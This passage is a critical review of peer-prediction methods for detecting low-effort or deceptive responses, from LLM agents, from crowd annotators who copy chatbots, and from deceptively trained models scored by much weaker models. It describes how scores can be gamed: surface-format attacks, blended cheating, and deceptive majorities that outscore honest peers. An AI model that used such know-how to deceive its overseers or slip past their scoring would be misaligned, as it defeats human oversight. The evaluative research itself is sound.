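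Length may also explain some of TVD-MI's success. Robertson and Koyejo report correlations with length below 0.4 and conclude that the scores measure more than verbosity. They are probably right, but a correlation of 0.4 would still account for 16% of the variation. The agent limited to three bullet points of five words each averaged 15 words per summary, so a word count could detect it.

### Four ways to alter the surface

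To test resistance to manipulation, Robertson and Koyejo altered the Reddit summaries in four ways meant to preserve their meaning. They changed the capitalization, imposed a standard format, added constant padding, and inserted markers that describe the context. The next table shows the effect on AUC and *d*.

| Alteration | TVD-MI, AUC | GPPM, AUC | Difference of Entropies, AUC | TVD-MI, change in *d* | GPPM, change in *d* | Difference of Entropies, change in *d* |
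|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.772 | 0.638 | 0.689 | – | – | – |
| Capitalization | 0.708 | 0.562 | 0.618 | −2.26 | −0.54 | −1.25 |
| Standard format | 0.746 | 0.577 | 0.583 | −1.34 | +0.14 | −2.11 |
| Padding | 0.760 | 0.603 | 0.614 | −0.44 | −0.24 | −1.41 |
| Context markers | 0.716 | 0.608 | 0.553 | −1.90 | −0.12 | −3.44 |

TVD-MI was the most robust method by AUC. Its lowest value, 0.708, is higher than any other method achieved on unaltered text. Robertson and Koyejo describe the fall from 0.77 to 0.71 as an 8% loss. Measuring the loss relative to the 0.5 expected from guessing is more informative, and the change in capitalization removed 24% of TVD-MI's advantage over guessing. On average, the four alterations removed about 15% of that advantage for TVD-MI, 37% for GPPM and 51% for the Difference of Entropies.

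Robertson and Koyejo also write that the LLM judge collapsed to random performance, but its AUC was already near chance, falling from 0.541 to between 0.505 and 0.537.

Of the three elicitation scores, GPPM had the most stable group separation. Its *d* fell by an average of 0.19 from 3.76, or 5%, while TVD-MI's fell by 1.48 from 7.23, or about 20%. TVD-MI's loss matters little for comparing groups, because averages with a *d* of 5.7 still hardly overlap. But TVD-MI is bounded, so its larger loss than GPPM's conflicts with the prediction that bounded measures lose less than unbounded ones. GPPM and the Difference of Entropies both use unbounded log-probabilities, yet they had the smallest and largest average losses of the three, respectively.

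The size of the loss for the Difference of Entropies is unclear. Its *d* on Reddit was 2.52 in the main results, so a drop of 3.44 from the context markers would put the problematic agents ahead of the good-faith agents. But in discussing the attacks, Robertson and Koyejo give the starting value as 3.76, which is GPPM's figure in the main results. With that starting value, the good-faith agents would stay slightly ahead.

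TVD-MI's raw scores rose under all four alterations, from 0.03 for padding to 0.11 for the context markers, though the rise for padding is within the margin of error. None of the alterations adds information about the story, so the increase must come from the scoring model's errors. The altered text may have made real matches easier to recognise, which would reduce the error that Robertson later called regret, or it may have made GPT-4o-mini more likely to judge any two summaries as related. The lower AUC suggests that the second effect contributed, since bad responses became harder to distinguish from good ones as the scores rose.

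Robertson and Koyejo interpret the rise as consistent with theory, arguing that a bounded measure prevents deflated scores but cannot stop someone from adding misleading patterns. This interpretation makes the theory hard to disprove. A payment scheme is supposed to prevent people from raising their scores without new information, but here a mechanical change of format raised them. The log-probability scores also rose under three of the four alterations, in one case by 0.97, but they use different units from TVD-MI, so the sizes of the increases are not directly comparable.

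The experiment cannot isolate the effect of boundedness because the scores came from different models doing different tasks. GPT-4o-mini classified pairs for TVD-MI, while Llama predicted text token by token for the other two scores. GPT-4o-mini may be less sensitive to odd formatting than Llama's token probabilities are. A fairer test would compute a bounded and an unbounded measure from the same model's answers. Theorem 3.3 does not resolve the question either, since it does not cover language models that score text.

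The four attacks are also a limited sample, and Robertson and Koyejo applied them only to the Reddit stories, the domain where TVD-MI had its highest *d* and highest AUC before any alteration. The abstract gives TVD-MI's AUC under attack as 0.70 to 0.77, but the measured range was 0.708 to 0.760. The abstract's range is roughly what TVD-MI scored across the translation and summarization domains without attacks.

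### Compression or the type of task

Robertson and Koyejo predicted that detection would get steadily worse as responses became shorter relative to their sources, reasoning that a method has less to compare when a response leaves out most of the source. A translation is about as long as the original, while the peer reviews were about a twentieth as long as the papers.

The straight-line prediction did not hold. For TVD-MI, a straight line explained only 5% of the variation in *d* between domains, while a single-peaked curve explained 67%. The curves peaked at ratios of 9.6 for the Difference of Entropies, 11.0 for GPPM and 11.2 for TVD-MI, which Robertson and Koyejo round to about 10 to 1.

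Robertson and Koyejo explain the peak in detection as a trade-off. A translator has little freedom, so good and bad translations of a sentence may look much alike. A reviewer has so much freedom that two honest reviews may differ as much as an honest and a dishonest one. Summaries lie in between, with enough variation to show an agent's strategy but not enough to hide it. Robertson and Koyejo also estimated the effective rank, or number of independent ways in which the agents' responses varied, and found that detection was best when it was about three.

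The ten data points are weak evidence that compression is the cause, though the explanation is plausible. The two translation domains have the lowest compression ratios, the only peer-review domain has the highest, and the seven summarization domains fall in between. Among the summarization domains, TVD-MI shows no peak near 10. Its highest *d* is at a ratio of 16.1, and it still reaches 6.69 at 18.5. It then falls to 1.82 for peer review at 20.2, which is too abrupt a change for such a small increase in compression to explain.

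The type of task predicts TVD-MI's results better than the curve does. The average *d* for each of the three types explains about 95% of the variation, compared with 67% for the curve, and both descriptions have three adjustable numbers. The comparison somewhat favors the task averages, because the single peer-review domain fits its own average perfectly. Still, reviews differ from summaries in more than length, since they contain opinions about a paper and honest reviewers can notice different things. Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking for summaries of the same articles at several lengths, or for reviews of short and long papers.

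### How far an instruction to misbehave resembles misbehaviour

Prompting gives researchers control they lack with real reviewers. They know which instruction each agent received, and differences in ability cannot explain the gap between the groups because one model wrote nearly all the responses. The study is therefore good evidence that content changes such as replacing facts or dropping details reduce measured overlap with other responses.

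The analysis labels each response by its prompt, but GPT-4o-mini did not always follow its prompts closely, so a label may not match what the agent did. Some labels are also debatable. Among the translators, a sarcastic agent and one that used only words a child could understand count as low-effort, while an agent told to add numbers and statistics where possible counts as faithful. A better score could partly reflect closer agreement with these labels rather than better detection of shirking.

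The low-effort agents also gained nothing by doing less work. A person who skims a paper saves time, whereas GPT-4o-mini wrote a thin summary because its prompt required one. The study can therefore test whether thin work scores lower, but not whether scoring would make anyone work harder.

The strategic agents also just followed instructions. None of them knew about the score or received a reward for raising it, and the four surface alterations were fixed in advance. An agent trying to pass could keep most of the expected details and change only the one that mattered, and TVD-MI might then measure almost as much overlap as before. It could also learn from rejected attempts, which no agent in the study could do.

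The mix of agents probably made detection easier too. In each domain, about half or more of the agents belonged to the good-faith group, and each problematic agent was problematic in a different way. Two agents that altered facts separately would seldom invent the same details, so their responses would rarely support each other. By contrast, copies of a model that had learned the same bias in training could all distort an article in the same way. Their responses would then match, and if they made up most of the pool, an honest agent could receive a low score instead.

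## Experiments on annotators who copy a language model

When several human annotators copy their answers from one language model, their labels match, so a method that rewards agreement may rank them above people who did the work. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, proposed a score for this case. Whoever is paying for the labels also has a language model label the items, and workers earn credit only for agreement with each other that the model's answers don't account for.

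### Why multiple-choice labels need their own method

A detector can analyse the style and vocabulary of a copied review, but not a label such as "toxic", which looks the same whoever chose it. Researchers therefore tend to watch how people work. For *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), researchers had people label posts about well-being. They told participants not to use AI, blocked known AI browser agents and flagged anyone who copied text from an item. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) reports that copying or pasting large amounts of text was a highly effective sign of model use in surveys. It also recommends open-ended questions, because models answer them in distinctive ways. These checks can miss a worker who only clicks on options, because that worker writes nothing to analyse and can photograph the screen instead of copying the text.

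Many studies also include attention checks, which instruct the worker to pick a particular option. A correct answer shows that a person or a model read the item. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech in German TikTok comments, one annotator passed the checks but had an average kappa of only 0.13 with the other annotators on one of the two questions. Kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, where 0 is the chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers excluded that annotator. Comparing annotators with each other would not expose a group who had all copied one model, because they would agree closely.

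### Scoring what workers share beyond the model

Zhang and colleagues treat a language model's label as the low-effort signal and a worker's careful judgment as the high-effort signal. A naive cheater answers some items honestly and guesses or copies the rest. An arbitrary cheater can do anything, including blending an honest answer with the model's, for example by reporting "toxic" if either is "toxic". Zhang and colleagues consider such blending unrealistic for people trying to save effort.

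Their conditioned correlated agreement mechanism extends a 2016 method called correlated agreement. It has four steps:

1. The requester has a language model label the items, then groups the items by that label.
2. Within each group, the requester works out which pairs of answers count as agreement. A pair counts if two workers give it more often on the same item than chance would predict. For yes-or-no questions this normally means identical answers, but on a five-point scale "slightly better" might agree with "clearly better".
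3. For each item a worker labelled, the requester picks a random peer who labelled it too. The worker gains a point if their answers agree. The worker loses a point if their answer agrees with the peer's answer to a different item from the same group.
4. The requester averages the points within each group and weights each group by its share of the items.

If Z is the label from the requester's model, the expected score is

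score = Σ Pr(Z = k) · [ Pr(agree on same item | Z = k) − Pr(agree on different items | Z = k) ],

where the sum runs over the possible labels k.

Among the comments that the requester's model labels "toxic", suppose honest workers each call 70% toxic, and two honest workers agree on 70% of the comments they both label. Their answers to different comments would both be "toxic" 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and both be "not toxic" 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), so they would agree 58% of the time. An honest worker therefore scores 0.70 − 0.58 = 0.12. A worker who copies the model always says "toxic", which matches an honest peer's answer 70% of the time both on the same comment and on different comments, so the copier scores 0.70 − 0.70 = 0.

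Without the grouping, workers would gain by copying the model. Suppose the model labels half of all comments "toxic". On the other half, suppose honest workers say "not toxic" 70% of the time and again agree on 70% of shared comments.

| Pair of workers | Agree on same item | Agree on different items, no groups | Score without groups | Score with groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two honest workers | 70% | 50% | 0.20 | 0.12 |
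| A copier and an honest worker | 70% | 50% | 0.20 | 0 |
| Two copiers | 100% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 |

The score needs many items per worker. On one comment, it would separate an honest worker from a copier with an AUC of only 0.55. Averaging the score over 73 comments raises the AUC to about 0.87.

When workers are honest, the expected score equals the TVD-MI within each group, averaged over the groups. Like Kong and Schoenebeck, Zhang and colleagues leave out the factor of ½, so the information values they report, including those below, are doubled. Their formula would give 0.24 in this example, although their algorithm gives a score of 0.12.

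### Which assumptions held

The example assumes that the copier and the requester got identical labels. But language models usually choose their answers partly at random, so two runs of the same model can differ, and two copiers may still share something missing from the requester's run.

To rule out arbitrary cheating, Zhang and colleagues need two strong conditions. Once the requester's label is known, a cheater's label must add almost no information about the true answer. Two cheaters' labels must also be almost independent given the true answer and the requester's label. If both conditions hold within small errors, cheaters can gain only a limited amount, but that limit grows quickly with the number of possible answers. With errors of 0.01 throughout, the limit is 0.28 for a yes-or-no question, which is more than the honest score in the example, and 3.25 for a five-point scale, which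 is more than anyone can score.

Blending can pay even where plain copying does not. Consider comments that the requester's model labels harmless. Suppose all careful workers flag the same 10% of them, while the cheaters' model flags 8%, with no relation to the workers' choices. Careful workers then score 0.18 and copiers 0.15. Workers who flag a comment whenever either they or the model would flag it all flag the same 17.2% of the comments and score 0.28. (Zhang and colleagues give a different example, which breaks their own rule that a worker's judgment and a model's label are related only through the truth.)

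A weaker condition is enough against naive cheating. Conditional on the requester's label, the answers of two honest workers must share more information than those of an honest worker and a copier, and more than those of two copiers.

Zhang and colleagues checked these conditions on two sets of subjective labels. In the first, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, judged whether 3,459 social media comments were hateful, offensive or toxic. Five workers labelled each comment. In the second, people recruited through the survey platform Prolific compared 10,461 pairs of model answers on a five-point scale, producing the kind of preference labels that companies use to train language models. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and small versions of Gemma, Phi and Mistral label every item three times, so that separate runs could represent the requester and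 two cheaters. Llama and Gemini refused to answer the toxicity questions.

The strong conditions usually failed. In the preference data, two models' labels always shared more than the 0.05 that random answers would produce, even after conditioning. Zhang and colleagues write that this holds for all their results, but 20 of the 25 values for hatefulness are below 0.05.

The weaker condition almost always held when the requester used the same model as the cheater. In every dataset, two people shared more with each other than a person did with a copier. Two people also shared more than two copiers did in 99 of 100 combinations of models and questions. The exception was GPT-4 on the preference data, where two copiers shared 0.256 and two people shared 0.225. GPT-4 was the strongest of the five models, so this failure may be a better guide to current models than the other 99 results.

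Conditioning on a different model worked less well, often leaving a substantial overlap between the copier's labels and people's. Conditioning on GPT-4 was more effective than conditioning on GPT-3.5. In the preference data, a GPT-3.5 copier and a GPT-4 copier still shared 0.197 when the requester conditioned on GPT-3.5, but only 0.072 when the requester conditioned on GPT-4. The other three questions showed the same pattern, so a requester who can run only one model should probably choose the stronger one.

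### Detecting simulated cheaters

Because nobody knows which of the original workers cheated, Zhang and colleagues treated them all as honest and replaced some with simulated cheaters of three types. Copiers gave a model's label for every item. Random cheaters chose labels at random, in proportion to how common each one was. Biased cheaters gave the most common label 90% of the time and otherwise guessed. Each type made up between 0 and 20% of the crowd, varying from trial to trial.

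The comparison included four other methods. Plain agreement counts how often a worker matches others, and correlated agreement is the 2016 method without conditioning. A third method counts only agreements that differ from the requester's model. The fourth, expectation–maximization (EM), alternates between estimating the true labels and each worker's error rates. The table gives average AUCs for separating original workers from all three types of cheater. The last column gives each method's worst average across five models and four questions.

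| Method | Preference data, GPT-4 copiers | Preference data, Phi copiers | Worst of 20 averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agreement | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Correlated agreement | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Agreement that differs from the model | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| EM | 0.68 | 0.97 | 0.68 |
| Conditioned correlated agreement | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.78 |

The conditioned score was best or tied for best in 15 of the 20 settings, and its worst result was far better than any other method's worst result. EM did better than the conditioned score on the preference data when the copiers used Phi or GPT-3.5, perhaps because those models' labels differed from people's, which made the copiers easier to detect. A requester who doesn't know what kind of cheating to expect has good reason to prefer the conditioned score.

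An AUC of 0.85 would still lead to many false accusations. If 20 of 100 workers cheat, both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, and the requester dismisses the 20 lowest scorers, about 12 of them would be cheaters and 8 would be honest. Some of the original workers may also have been cheating, which would make the measured AUC too low. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that some honest workers scored poorly because they had harder items.

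The simulations also capped copiers at 20% of the crowd, so most peers were honest. The weaker condition does not guarantee that an honest worker will outscore a copier when most peers copy. With GPT-4 on the preference data, two copiers' answers have more in common than a copier's and an honest worker's do, so honest workers would tend to score lowest in a crowd of mostly copiers.

Running the model on every item may be unnecessary. When 15% of annotators were copiers, running it on half of the items was enough to beat unconditioned correlated agreement in every case except GPT-3.5 copiers on the hatefulness question. Where people's labels differed clearly from the model's, 20% of the items could be enough.

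Requesters usually don't know which model a cheater used. Zhang and colleagues suggest computing a separate score for each likely model and keeping the lowest, since an honest worker should score reasonably well for every model. This was the most robust method when each copier chose at random between two models, but the requester had samples from both. If every cheater uses a different model, their labels have less in common and older methods such as EM can find them. The detection experiments did not include the hard case, in which a group of copiers share a model that the requester has never sampled.

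### An extension to reviews

In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues adapt the method to free text. GPT-4 converts each peer review into 19 numbers, one for each topic such as clarity, novelty or reproducibility. A topic gets 1 if the review praises it, −1 if the review criticizes it and 0 if neither applies. The requester does the same for a review written by a model and removes whatever part of each human review points in the same direction:

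φ(X)′ = φ(X) − (φ(X) · u) u,

where φ(X) is the list of numbers for review X and u is the list for the model's review, scaled to length 1. A reviewer's score is the cosine similarity between what remains of their review and what remains of a peer's.

Suppose there are three topics, and the model's review praises the first two and ignores the third, giving (1, 1, 0). One reviewer writes (1, −1, −1) and another writes (1, 0, −1). The adjustment raises their similarity from 0.82 to 0.94 because it removes some of the praise that the second reviewer shares with the model. Before the adjustment, a review copied from the model has a similarity of 0.5 with the second reviewer's. The adjustment reduces the copied review to (0, 0, 0).

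Zhang and colleagues tested this on human reviews of 500 papers from ICLR 2024, with 188 simulated reviewers who each handled five or eight papers. Up to 10% copied a model, and up to another 20% submitted some form of random scores. The adjusted similarity detected cheaters better than plain similarity. Simply penalizing resemblance to the model's review gave erratic results that depended on how many of the cheaters submitted random scores.

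The theorems do not cover this version, and Zhang and colleagues call it a heuristic. The 19 numbers also leave out most of what makes a review informative. "The experiments are weak" and a precise account of a flawed control group both become −1 for experiment design, so a vague reviewer who guesses the right complaints can get the same numbers as a careful one.

### Test questions and bonuses for preference annotators

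Requesters can also check workers directly with golden questions, which are items whose answers the requester already knows. These are hard to find in preference labelling because sensible people may disagree about which of two answers is better. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that a golden question needs a clear answer and should look like the other items. They select candidates with a reward model, a model trained to predict people's preferences, and keep the pairs on which it is most certain. On most of the six datasets they tried, the reward model matched the human label over 90% of the time in the tenth of pairs on which it was most certain.

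They tried golden questions on 90 annotators recruited through Prolific and compared the questions with attention checks such as "Please select the first option". Annotators who got every golden question right were more accurate on the remaining items than those who missed one, and this gap was larger than for the attention checks. Golden questions therefore seem better at finding careless annotators, but they are poorly suited to finding those who copy a chatbot, because a question that a reward model answers with great certainty is probably easy for a chatbot too.

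Expert checks are expensive for the same reason that golden questions are scarce. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, calculated how many labels an expert would have to inspect to tell a fully committed annotator from one who guesses on a set share of items. On three of four preference datasets the answer was roughly 100 to 500, even under optimistic assumptions. Their alternative is to show the annotator some pairs twice. If the annotator is careful on a share η of items and guesses on the rest, and a careful annotator's second answer is a coin flip with probability δ, the two answers match with probability

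½ + ½ · η(1 − δ).

With δ = 0.1, an annotator who is always careful matches 95% of the time, and one who guesses on a fifth of items matches 86% of the time. This check requires no expert and allows for unusual tastes. But a worker who copies a model may be at least as consistent as a careful person. A worker who always picks the first answer may be too, unless the requester swaps the order of the answers. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes measuring consistency under changes of order and wording as well as over time, and giving unreliable annotators less weight in training.

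Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, designed a peer prediction scheme that sets payments for comparisons when each person judges only one pair. The scheme relies on preferences being roughly transitive, meaning that if most people prefer A to B and B to C, they will also prefer A to C. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium, and it pays more than any other equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy. But a language model's preferences may also be transitive, so the scheme would need some form of conditioning to discourage copying.

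### When the model labels better than people

Conditioning on the model's labels rewards workers only for information those labels lack. Suppose the requester's model is wrong on a share p of items, equally often for each label, and two workers always answer a yes-or-no question correctly. They agree on every shared item, and they agree with probability (1 − p)² + p² on different items that the model labeled the same way. Each worker's score is the difference, 2p(1 − p). This is 0.32 if the model is wrong 20% of the time, but only 0.02 if it is wrong 1% of the time, which is barely more than a copier scores.

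Zhang and colleagues warn that once models are much better than people, the method may reward errors that people share. They therefore recommend it for subjective questions, or for tasks where human experts set the standard. A company that wants to know which of two answers people prefer still needs people, even if a model writes better answers than any of them. For mathematics and code, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) found language models already more efficient and reliable than human annotators, and people who used models as tools did better than people working alone.

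Honest use of such tools would also lower a worker's score. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators, some of whom saw a model's suggested labels. The suggestions made them more confident but no faster, and moved their labels towards the model's. The conditioned score would give such annotators less credit even if they had considered every item. Zhang and colleagues leave distinguishing helpful assistance from cheating to future work.

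*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) analyses a similar difficulty with paying for accuracy when workers check a model's labels. Suppose a worker who makes an effort e, between 0 and 1, catches a fraction e of the model's errors at a personal cost of e²/2. If the requester pays R for each correct label and the model errs with probability p, the effort adds R · p · e to the worker's expected pay, so the worker's best choice is e = R · p. An effort of 0.5 costs the worker only 0.125, but to get it the requester must pay 5 per correct label when the model errs on 10% of items and 50 when it errs on 1%.

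Yin and colleagues prove that the cost of every payment rule based only on accuracy, including rules that check agreement with other workers, grows without limit as the model's errors disappear. They propose a kind of golden question in which the requester secretly replaces the model's answer with an error. The requester does this on a share ρ of items and pays a bonus b whenever the worker corrects one. The worker's best effort is now ρ · b, however rarely the model errs on its own. With errors planted in one item out of ten and a bonus of 5, the worker again chooses an effort of 0.5, and the bonuses cost an average of 0.25 per item.

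In simulations, combining this scheme with a better choice of items to label cut the budget needed for a given precision by about 80% on a political survey and 70% on protein data. The simulated workers behaved exactly as the theory assumes. The requester must also control the model that workers see, since a worker who consults a private chatbot never sees the planted errors. Yin and colleagues suggest adding items that such chatbots get wrong, but these items will be harder to find as models improve.

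Real annotators may respond less to money than the theory predicts. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators checked AI-generated labels for tables of emissions data. When they had to supply a correction for each label they marked as wrong, they made fewer corrections and let more errors through. Extra pay for the top performers made no meaningful difference.

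## Experiments on deceptive models scored by much weaker ones

In Robertson and Koyejo's study, GPT-4o-mini both wrote and scored the responses. But people who oversee a highly capable AI system may not have an equally capable scoring model that they trust. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) therefore used models with as few as 135 million parameters to score models up to 200 times larger. They also used the scores to retrain a model they had first trained to deceive.

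### How an answer earns its score

Several models, called participants, answer the same question. In each round, one participant is the source, whose answer is under test, and another is the target, whose answer serves as the peer response. The scoring model, which Qiu and colleagues call the expert, predicts the target's answer twice, once with the source's answer in the prompt and once without it. The source's score is

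log Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer),

which is the same pointwise mutual information that GEM uses. In one example, the target's answer has a log-probability of −309.0 on its own and −325.4 after the source's answer, so the source scores −16.4.

Every participant takes a turn as source with every other participant as target. Four participants and one scoring model need 12 comparisons per question, and 16 participants need 240. (The main algorithm, as printed, also compares each participant with itself, which would reward long or unusual answers. The proofs and a second version of the algorithm leave this comparison out.)

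The prompt presents the source and target as two students, Alice and Bob, who work independently. It includes three earlier questions with both students' answers, so that the scoring model can pick up each student's habits. It then gives the new question and Alice's answer, and the scoring model predicts Bob's.

GEM first reduces each review to a list of judgments, but Qiu and colleagues score the whole text, including the reasoning. The final answer takes up only a few tokens, so most of the score depends on how well one explanation predicts the wording of another. Writing style can affect the score, as it did when Lu and colleagues scored reviews without rewriting them first.

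### What the theorems require

The first theorem assumes that participants and scoring models share a prior, meaning that they all agree on the probability of every combination of answers. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium, by the logarithmic scoring rule, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher reward, by the data processing inequality. Each participant may alter only its own answer, so the theorem does not cover participants who share a secret code.

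In slides for their conference talk, Qiu and colleagues explain the idea with a puzzle. A circle of radius 1 rolls once around a circle of radius 3. How many turns does it make? The obvious answer is 3, but the correct answer is 4. Someone who knows this can guess that many others will say 3, but someone who believes the answer is 3 is unlikely to predict that others will say 4.

In the actual method, the scoring model makes these predictions instead of the participants, so its probabilities have to reflect that a surprising answer can be right and still be rare. Suppose that half of all puzzles are straightforward and everyone gives the obvious answer. The other half contain a trick, which 30% of people notice, and they all give the same correct answer. With accurate probabilities, someone who notices a trick expects a score of 0.07 nats for the correct answer and −0.04 for the obvious one,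 so honesty scores higher even though most peers are wrong. But a scoring model that assigns a 90% probability to the target repeating the source's answer would give the correct answer an average of −0.96 and the popular mistake −0.08. A participant paid according to those scores would do better to repeat the mistake.

A participant also has no reason to report something that nobody else knows, because it cannot help predict anyone else's answer. Qiu and colleagues suggest making the group large and diverse, so that no participant can be sure it is the only one with the information. They propose the same remedy for collusion, but in both cases call it "more like heuristics than robust solutions".

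The second theorem drops the shared prior. It assumes instead that the priors of all participants and scoring models are independent draws from one population. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium, with probability 1 − δ, if the number of participants and the number of scoring models are both at least

(16(I₀ + L₀) / ε) · log[ (I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ ].

Here ε is the most a participant can gain by answering dishonestly, and |A| is the number of possible answers. I₀ limits how strongly one answer can predict another, and L₀ limits how far two priors can differ about an answer.

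If a question has four options and everyone gives each option a probability of at least 1%, I₀ and L₀ are at most about 4.6 nats each. To keep the possible gain below 0.1 nats with 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 7,500 participants and as many scoring models. For free text of up to about 1,000 characters, the same limits would require more than seven million of each. The proof also refers to a term in 1/ε², so the true requirement may be higher.

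Qiu and colleagues used between 2 and 16 participants and at most six scoring models, with only one scoring model in the training experiment. A model with 135 million parameters and one with 8 billion can't plausibly be treated as draws from the same population, because the larger model knows far more. The theorems give a reason to try the method, but the evidence that very weak scoring models work comes from the experiments.

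### Retraining a deceptive model

The 37,079 questions came from standard tests such as MATH and MMLU and covered 85 domains, including mathematics, medicine, law and general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues turned the multiple-choice questions into open ones and used the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

The researchers first trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers. To undo this training, they collected answers from four copies of Llama 3.1 8B, one of which they had instructed to deceive. SmolLM-135M, a model about 60 times smaller, scored the answers. The researchers then paired high-scoring answers with low-scoring answers to the same questions and trained the deceptive model on 120,000 such pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other.

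Before any of this training, the model's accuracy was 50.80%.

| Steps of deceptive training | Accuracy afterwards | Best accuracy after retraining | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 43.10% | 47.91% | 62% |
| 5,000 | 37.45% | 44.08% | 50% |
| 7,000 | 34.24% | 43.23% | 54% |

Retraining recovered just under half of the drop in accuracy after 5,000 steps of deceptive training and only slightly over half after 7,000, though the abstract describes this as most of the drop. These shares are based on the highest accuracies the retrained models reached, and an overseer without an answer key could not tell which stage of training was best.

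For comparison, Qiu and colleagues repeated the retraining with pairs ranked by an LLM judge, once using SmolLM-135M and once using the much larger Mistral 7B. Neither judge's rankings restored as much accuracy as the peer prediction scores from SmolLM-135M, which is impressive because a model that small contains very little information about law or medicine.

The set-up made recovery easier than it would be in practice, though, because three of the four copies that supplied answers were honest, undamaged versions of the model under repair. Whenever the score ranked the deceptive copy last, the training pushed the damaged model back towards what it would have said originally. Overseers of a new system that has learned to deceive may not have an honest version of it. Retraining also had little effect on undamaged models, so there is no sign that it taught Llama anything new. The judges' weaker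 results suggest that the ranking mattered, but a control that trained on the honest copies' answers without any scores would show how much.

Qiu and colleagues also conclude that the method is robust against optimization pressure, but they fixed the training pairs in advance, so the model never generated new answers during training and learned from their scores. A model that trains on its own scored answers over many rounds has far more opportunity to find text that SmolLM overrates.

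### Smaller scoring models, clearer separation

The evaluation experiments test whether the scores can separate honest answers from deceptive ones without any training. All participants in a test were copies of one model: Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 2 27B. Some were prompted to give detailed and informative answers, and others to give false but extremely convincing ones. A further step removed caveats and any admission that an answer was false. The six scoring models ranged from SmolLM-135M to Qwen2.5-7B, and each also served as an LLM judge that graded answers from 1 to 10.

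Qiu and colleagues measured success by fitting a logistic regression, which turns each score into a probability that the answer came from an honest participant. They then computed the loss, which is the average of −log(probability given to the correct label). Always guessing 50% gives a loss of ln 2, or 0.693. A loss of 0.6 is equivalent to giving the correct label a probability of 55% each time, and a loss of 0.3 is equivalent to 74%. A loss above 0.693 is worse than guessing, and suggests that deceptive answers tended to get the higher scores.

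By this measure, peer prediction improved as the scoring model became smaller relative to the participants. Peer prediction with SmolLM-135M separated honest from deceptive answers better than Qwen2.5-7B did as a judge. The judges did worse than guessing when the participants were 5 to 20 times their size.

Qiu and colleagues explain the pattern by comparing the scoring model to a juror. A capable juror can mostly work out the answer alone, so a witness adds little. A weak juror has to rely on the witness, so an honest witness helps more and a dishonest one misleads more. Invented figures illustrate the effect on the score.

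| Log-probability of an honest target's answer | Strong scoring model | Weak scoring model |
|---|---|---|
| With no source | −100 | −300 |
| After an honest source | −97 | −280 |
| After a deceptive source | −102 | −306 |
| Gap between the two sources' scores | 5 | 26 |

The strong model already has the question, so its baseline includes whatever it can work out unaided. In effect, it conditions on its own knowledge, so repeating that knowledge earns no credit.

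This explanation is plausible, but the results could also have a simpler one. A very small model may predict the target largely by copying words and phrases from the source. The honest participants were copies of one model with one prompt, so their answers probably used similar wording. The deceptive participants had a different prompt, and removing caveats may have changed their style further. If so, a small scoring model could separate the two groups without detecting which answers were true. Comparing the scores with a simple count of shared words would help test this.

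The scoring models also differed in family. The two smallest were SmolLM models and the other four were Qwen models, so with Llama 3.1 8B as the participant, every size gap above a factor of 16 also involved a change of family. The size gap also predicts losses poorly across participants. In an appendix that uses a variant of the score, losses for the 2-billion- and 8-billion-parameter participants fell to around 0.3, while those for the 27-billion-parameter participants stayed near 0.6 or above, even though that group includes the widest gap. The trend must also reverse at some point, since a scoring model that cannot use the source's answer at all would give everyone a score of about zero.

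SmolLM-360M gave nearly every answer a score between 9 and 10 out of 10, whether the answer was honest or not, so the judges' failure can also be explained by an inability to grade rather than by deception. A fairer comparison would use a judge that at least uses the whole scale, or one that compares two answers directly.

The honesty label records which prompt a participant had, not whether its answer was correct. Llama 3.1 8B got only about half of these questions right when trying to answer correctly, so many of the answers labelled honest were wrong. A participant with the deceptive prompt could also give a correct answer by accident. A score therefore does well on this metric if it detects the intention to mislead, or any stylistic trace of it, even where an honest mistake would harm the reader just as much.

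Other tests compared the scores with accuracy more directly. With Mistral 7B as the scoring model, larger Llama models tended to score higher, across sizes of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The correlation between average scores and accuracy was 0.66 across science and technical subjects and 0.80 in mathematics. In other subjects it was 0.33. It was only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores went with lower accuracy. Overseers most need the method where answers are hard to check by other means, which is seldom true in mathematics.

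Prompted deception may also differ from deception that a model has learned. Qiu and colleagues therefore tested MisleadLM, a model that became misleading through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. The other participants came from different model families. Weaker scoring models again did better at identifying the deceptive answers. This is the best evidence that the score does more than detect copies of the same model with the same prompt, though the test included only one misleading model.

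### When honest participants lose their majority

By default, the main evaluation reused the training set-up, in which one participant in four was deceptive. In an appendix, Qiu and colleagues varied the number of deceptive participants, using four copies of Llama 3.1 8B as participants and Mistral 7B as the scoring model. A single deceptive participant scored below the honest ones, but when two or three of the four were deceptive, the deceptive ones scored higher.

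The deceptive participants did not coordinate, but sharing a model and a deceptive prompt was enough to reverse the ranking. With two honest and two deceptive participants, each has one peer of its own kind and two of the other. The deceptive pair can therefore score higher only if their answers predict honest answers better than honest answers predict theirs, or if their answers predict each other better than honest answers predict each other. The second seems more likely, because a model asked for a convincing falsehood may repeatedly give the same common misconception.

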